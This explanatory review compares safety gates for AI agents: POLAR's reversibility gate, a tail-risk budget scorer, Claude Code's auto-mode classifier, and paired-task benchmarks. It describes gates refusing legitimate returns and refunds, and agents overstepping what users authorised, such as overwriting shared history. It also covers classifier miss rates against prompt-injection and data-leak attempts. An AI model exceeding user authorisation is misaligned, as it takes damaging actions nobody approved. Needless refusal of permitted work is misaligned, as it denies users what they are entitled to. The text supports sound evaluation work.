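The researchers tested the gate with six language models on simulated customer-service tasks for an airline, a shop and a telecom company. They attempted 150 runs for each combination of model, domain and method. The reward, between 0 and 1, measures whether the agent completed the task correctly.

| Domain | Models with a higher average reward | Change in average reward |
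|---|---|---|
| Airline | 4 of 6 | −0.12 to +0.18 |
| Retail | 1 of 6 | −0.24 to +0.03 |
| Telecom | 3 of 6 | −0.06 to +0.05 |

The gate therefore raised the reward in 8 of 18 combinations. The four airline gains were among the weaker agents, while the two strongest did worse with the gate. A second analysis includes only matched pairs of runs, one with the gate and one without, in which both finished without technical errors. There, the 95 percent interval is entirely above zero in four combinations and entirely below zero in four others, and the single retail gain disappears.

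In retail, the gate most often blocked returns, exchanges and cancellations, which it treated as external side effects with a score of 0. Customers regularly ask for all three. With one model, the gate blocked the return tool 150 times. *POLAR* calls these refusals only a plausible explanation for the lower rewards, because nobody labelled the blocked calls as legitimate or harmful. The gate would probably block the shop's $400 refund too.

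The airline gains may not come from the analysis of undo steps. In a separate experiment with one model, the researchers removed every relation except exact inverses. The airline tools have no exact inverses, so the gate refused nearly every change. Reward rose by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full method, and the intervals overlap almost completely. Presumably a weak agent makes so many wrong changes that it scores better when it can change almost nothing.

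*POLAR* stresses that a higher reward does not measure prevented harm. An agent can fail a task without hurting anyone, or do something dangerous while completing one. The results do not support claims that the gate makes agents safer or that it is better than a simple blocker.

The researchers also built a version that asks the customer for confirmation, but they withheld its results because the archived records conflicted. This version looks for words of consent in the customer's last three messages, and its list includes "please". A customer who writes "please check my order" might appear to have approved a cancellation.

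### A budget for tail risk

*Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* uses a form of weighted score and compares it with a budget for the whole task. The hand-set part of the cost of a call is

cost = base × operation × destination × personal data + name penalty.

The base is 0.5, 2, 6 or 12, depending on a risk level that the software assigns mostly from keywords. The operation factor is 0.8 for reading, 1.3 for writing, 1.8 for sending data over a network, and 2.2 for anything irreversible. The other terms increase the result if the call has an outside recipient, includes personal data, or uses a tool with a suspicious name. A language model's rating then adjusts it.

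For each step, the software samples 200 possible outputs and estimates a risk score for each. It averages roughly the worst 5 percent, giving the most weight to the very worst, because an ordinary average would hide a rare disaster among many low scores. If the result exceeds what remains of a budget of 20, the software rejects the step and the agent tries another. After repeated failures, the software ends the task.

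The budget limits the total, but it makes the decision about one action depend on unrelated earlier ones. Under the hand-set part of the formula, a file edit at the medium level uses 2 × 1.3 = 2.6 of the budget, and deleting a volume at the high level uses 6 × 2.2 = 13.2. The shop's agent could delete the volume at the start of a task. After three of those file edits, only 12.2 of the budget would remain, so the gate would block the same deletion.

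The paper reports a false-positive rate of 36.68 percent and a false-negative rate of 3.93 percent with GPT-4o on the AgentDojo test set. It defines the false-positive rate as the share of harmless cases that a defence flags, and the false-negative rate as the share of risky cases that it misses. A comparison with the paper's main results shows that the figures don't fit those definitions.

| Defence | Tasks completed | "False positives" | Successful attacks | "False negatives" |
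|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.74% | 43.26% | 47.51% | 47.51% |
| Sentinel | 10.19% | 89.81% | 4.96% | 4.96% |
| The tail-risk method | 63.32% | 36.68% | 3.93% | 3.93% |

In all seven rows of the paper's comparison, the false-positive rate is 100 minus the percentage of tasks completed, and the false-negative rate is the percentage of attacks that succeeded. An agent with no defence flags nothing, yet it has a false-positive rate of 43.26 percent because it failed that share of its tasks. The labels come from the benchmark's checks on tasks and attacks. Nobody labelled individual actions as harmful or harmless, so the figures do not measure how often the scorer is wrong.

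The underlying results still favour the method. With GPT-5.2, the defence reduced successful attacks from 6.78 to 1.36 percent, while completed tasks fell only from 76.91 to 76.43 percent. These results could be too optimistic, because the prompt for the language model that rates each call has an optional slot for the attacker's goal. If the researchers filled that slot during the tests, the scorer had information that no gate would have in real use.

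### Claude Code's auto mode

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask the user by default before running a command or changing a file. Users approved 93 percent of these requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Auto mode replaces most of the requests with a classifier, a language model that allows or blocks each action without scoring it. By 12 November 2026, auto mode was the default for interactive sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

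Some actions never reach the classifier. Claude Code immediately allows tools that can't change anything, and it allows edits to files in the project folder because the user can review them through version control. Shell commands, web requests and most other actions go to the classifier.

The classifier starts with more than 20 block rules, which cover irreversible destruction, leaks, weakened security, actions outside the trusted environment, and attempts to bypass review. It then checks whether a short list of exceptions applies, such as installing software the project already lists, and whether the user authorised the specific action. A request to "clean up old branches", for example, doesn't authorise the agent to delete branches from a shared server.

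The classifier makes this judgment from the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that they can't sway the classifier toward approval. It also removes the results of earlier calls, where attackers might have planted instructions.

When auto mode blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer route. Auto mode brings in the user only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. It is therefore a veto with exceptions for authorised actions.

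Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes two later changes. The classifier is now supposed to block commands that send code or secrets outside, even if the user asks, so she has to run the command herself or leave auto mode. Before a command that could discard unsaved work, the classifier also receives the current state of the project, so its decision on the same command can depend on what would be destroyed.

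#### Error rates

The classifier works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and leans toward blocking. The second reasons carefully about whatever the first one flagged. Anthropic measured both on its own data:

| Test | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked, from 10,000 real calls by employees | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Overeager actions missed, from 52 real cases | 6.6% | 17% |
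| Data leaks missed, from 1,000 synthetic attempts | 1.8% | 5.7% |

An overeager action is one where the agent tries to help but exceeds what the user authorised. A 17 percent miss rate on 52 cases is about nine misses, with a 95 percent interval of roughly 9 to 30 percent. This interval covers only chance variation. Anthropic collected the cases from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later, so the sample excludes dangerous actions nobody noticed.

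In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but misjudged what the user had consented to. In one case, a user asked the agent to clean up a proposed code change, and the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the project's shared history. A better reversibility class wouldn't have prevented that mistake, because the class was already correct.

Anthropic considers auto mode a large improvement for people who would otherwise turn off all checks, but arguably a step backward for those who review every action carefully. In *Auto mode for Claude Code*, which announced the feature, Anthropic recommended using it in isolated environments and warned that the classifier might not know enough about a user's systems to recognise a risk.

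#### The comparison with human reviewers

By August 2026 the approval rate for permission requests had reached 97 percent. Anthropic then reported a study of how well people review these requests. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers to do coding work in a test environment. Once in each session, the text of a permission request changed to show a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured.

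The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6 percent, and auto mode blocked 937, or 89 percent. Auto mode blocked 800 commands that the testers approved and allowed only 6 that they refused. People also became less careful during a session, refusing about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early on and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

This is strong evidence that asking people about everything works badly. In the formula for escalation, a d of 0.136 means that asking prevents less than a seventh of the loss it could prevent. But the testers had little to lose because the code wasn't theirs. An owner asked once a week about her own database would probably read the question more carefully. The comparison also covers only dangerous commands, so a gate that blocked every command would have scored 100 percent.

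Anthropic also had a model grade real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Among these, 6.3 percent of sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work. The grading scale also combines severity and irreversibility in one number, from 0 for a fully reversible local action to 10 for irreversible harm to a whole company, so it's unclear how to score a severe but reversible outage.

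All these figures are the company's own. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode independently in *Shall We Approve?* and found that it reduced harm but still let many harmful commands through.

### What a fair test needs

To count a gate's mistakes, a tester needs a way to tell which actions are harmful that doesn't rely on the gate. Wu and colleagues get their labels by building tasks in pairs. In 102 dangerous tasks, a user asks the agent to run a tool that secretly deletes or overwrites a protected file. Each has a counterpart with the same request and command but a harmless tool, so blocking the command there is a mistake.

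The pairs show whether a gate distinguishes harmful commands from harmless ones or just blocks many commands. TS-Guard, an existing safety model, blocked the harmful command in 8.8 percent of the dangerous tasks and also blocked 8.8 percent of the harmless twins, so it did no better than blocking commands at random.

Wu and colleagues built the test to evaluate their gate, Caper, which runs each command in an isolated copy of the workspace before deciding whether to allow it. A language model reviews a report of what changed, and Caper discards the changes if the model refuses. Caper blocked the harmful command in 84.3 percent of the dangerous tasks and blocked 1.0 percent of the twins. Without the report, the same reviewer blocked 61.8 percent of the twins. Asking it to predict the effects did not change that figure, so the improvement came from observing what the command did.

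This approach suits commands whose effects stay on one machine. A trial run can't take back an email or restore a volume at a cloud provider, so Caper cuts off the network during the trial. None of the hidden tools tried to detect the trial and avoid harmful actions until it was over.

A fair test also needs trivial gates for comparison. *POLAR*'s experiment with nearly blanket refusal served this purpose, and it changed the meaning of the airline results. Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Ajar*, include one gate that allows everything and another that refuses everything. They offer each gate calls that a task needs and calls that it doesn't, then report two figures. *Sufficiency* is the share of necessary calls that the gate allows, averaged over tasks. *Leakage* is

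weight of unnecessary calls allowed / weight of all unnecessary calls offered.

Refusing everything gives a perfect leakage of 0 and a sufficiency of 0, so neither trivial gate can look good on both measures.

Weighting unnecessary calls by harm still lets many minor calls count as much as a few serious ones. Sharma and colleagues set the weights by hand: 1 for a reversible read or draft, 3 for a reversible call that affects someone else, 9 for an irreversible call that affects only the user, and 27 for an irreversible call that affects someone else or moves money. Suppose a test includes 54 unnecessary reads and two unnecessary payments, for a total weight of 108. A gate that allows all the reads and no payments has a leakage of 0.5. A gate that allows both payments and no reads has the same leakage, though most owners would much prefer the first gate.

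Their labels also record whether a task needs a call, which differs from whether the call does harm. Checking a bank balance is harmless but counts as unnecessary if the task doesn't require it. The benchmark's own checks confirm 27 percent of the labels, and the rest depend on the rules that Sharma and colleagues used to generate the calls.

#### The cost of needless refusals

Even with perfect labels, error rates don't determine which gate is better. Anthropic's two stages provide an example. Suppose one action in 1,000 is dangerous, and the miss rates for overeager actions apply to all of them. Out of 100,000 actions, the results would be:

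| Gate | Dangerous actions allowed | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | About 7 | About 8,500 |
| Both stages | 17 | About 400 |

Adding the second stage avoids about 8,100 needless blocks and lets through about ten more dangerous actions. The stage is worth adding only if a dangerous action costs less than about 780 times as much as a needless block. If a needless block costs 10 cents of computing time while the agent finds another route, that threshold is $78, far less than most production databases are worth.

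That calculation leaves out the user's time. With the first stage alone, a session would reach its limit of 20 blocks after about 235 harmless actions, and Claude Code would start asking for approval again. With both stages, it would take about 5,000. Tests should count questions to a person as a burden, as Waghmare and Sufi did when their replay found slightly more of them in harmless runs.
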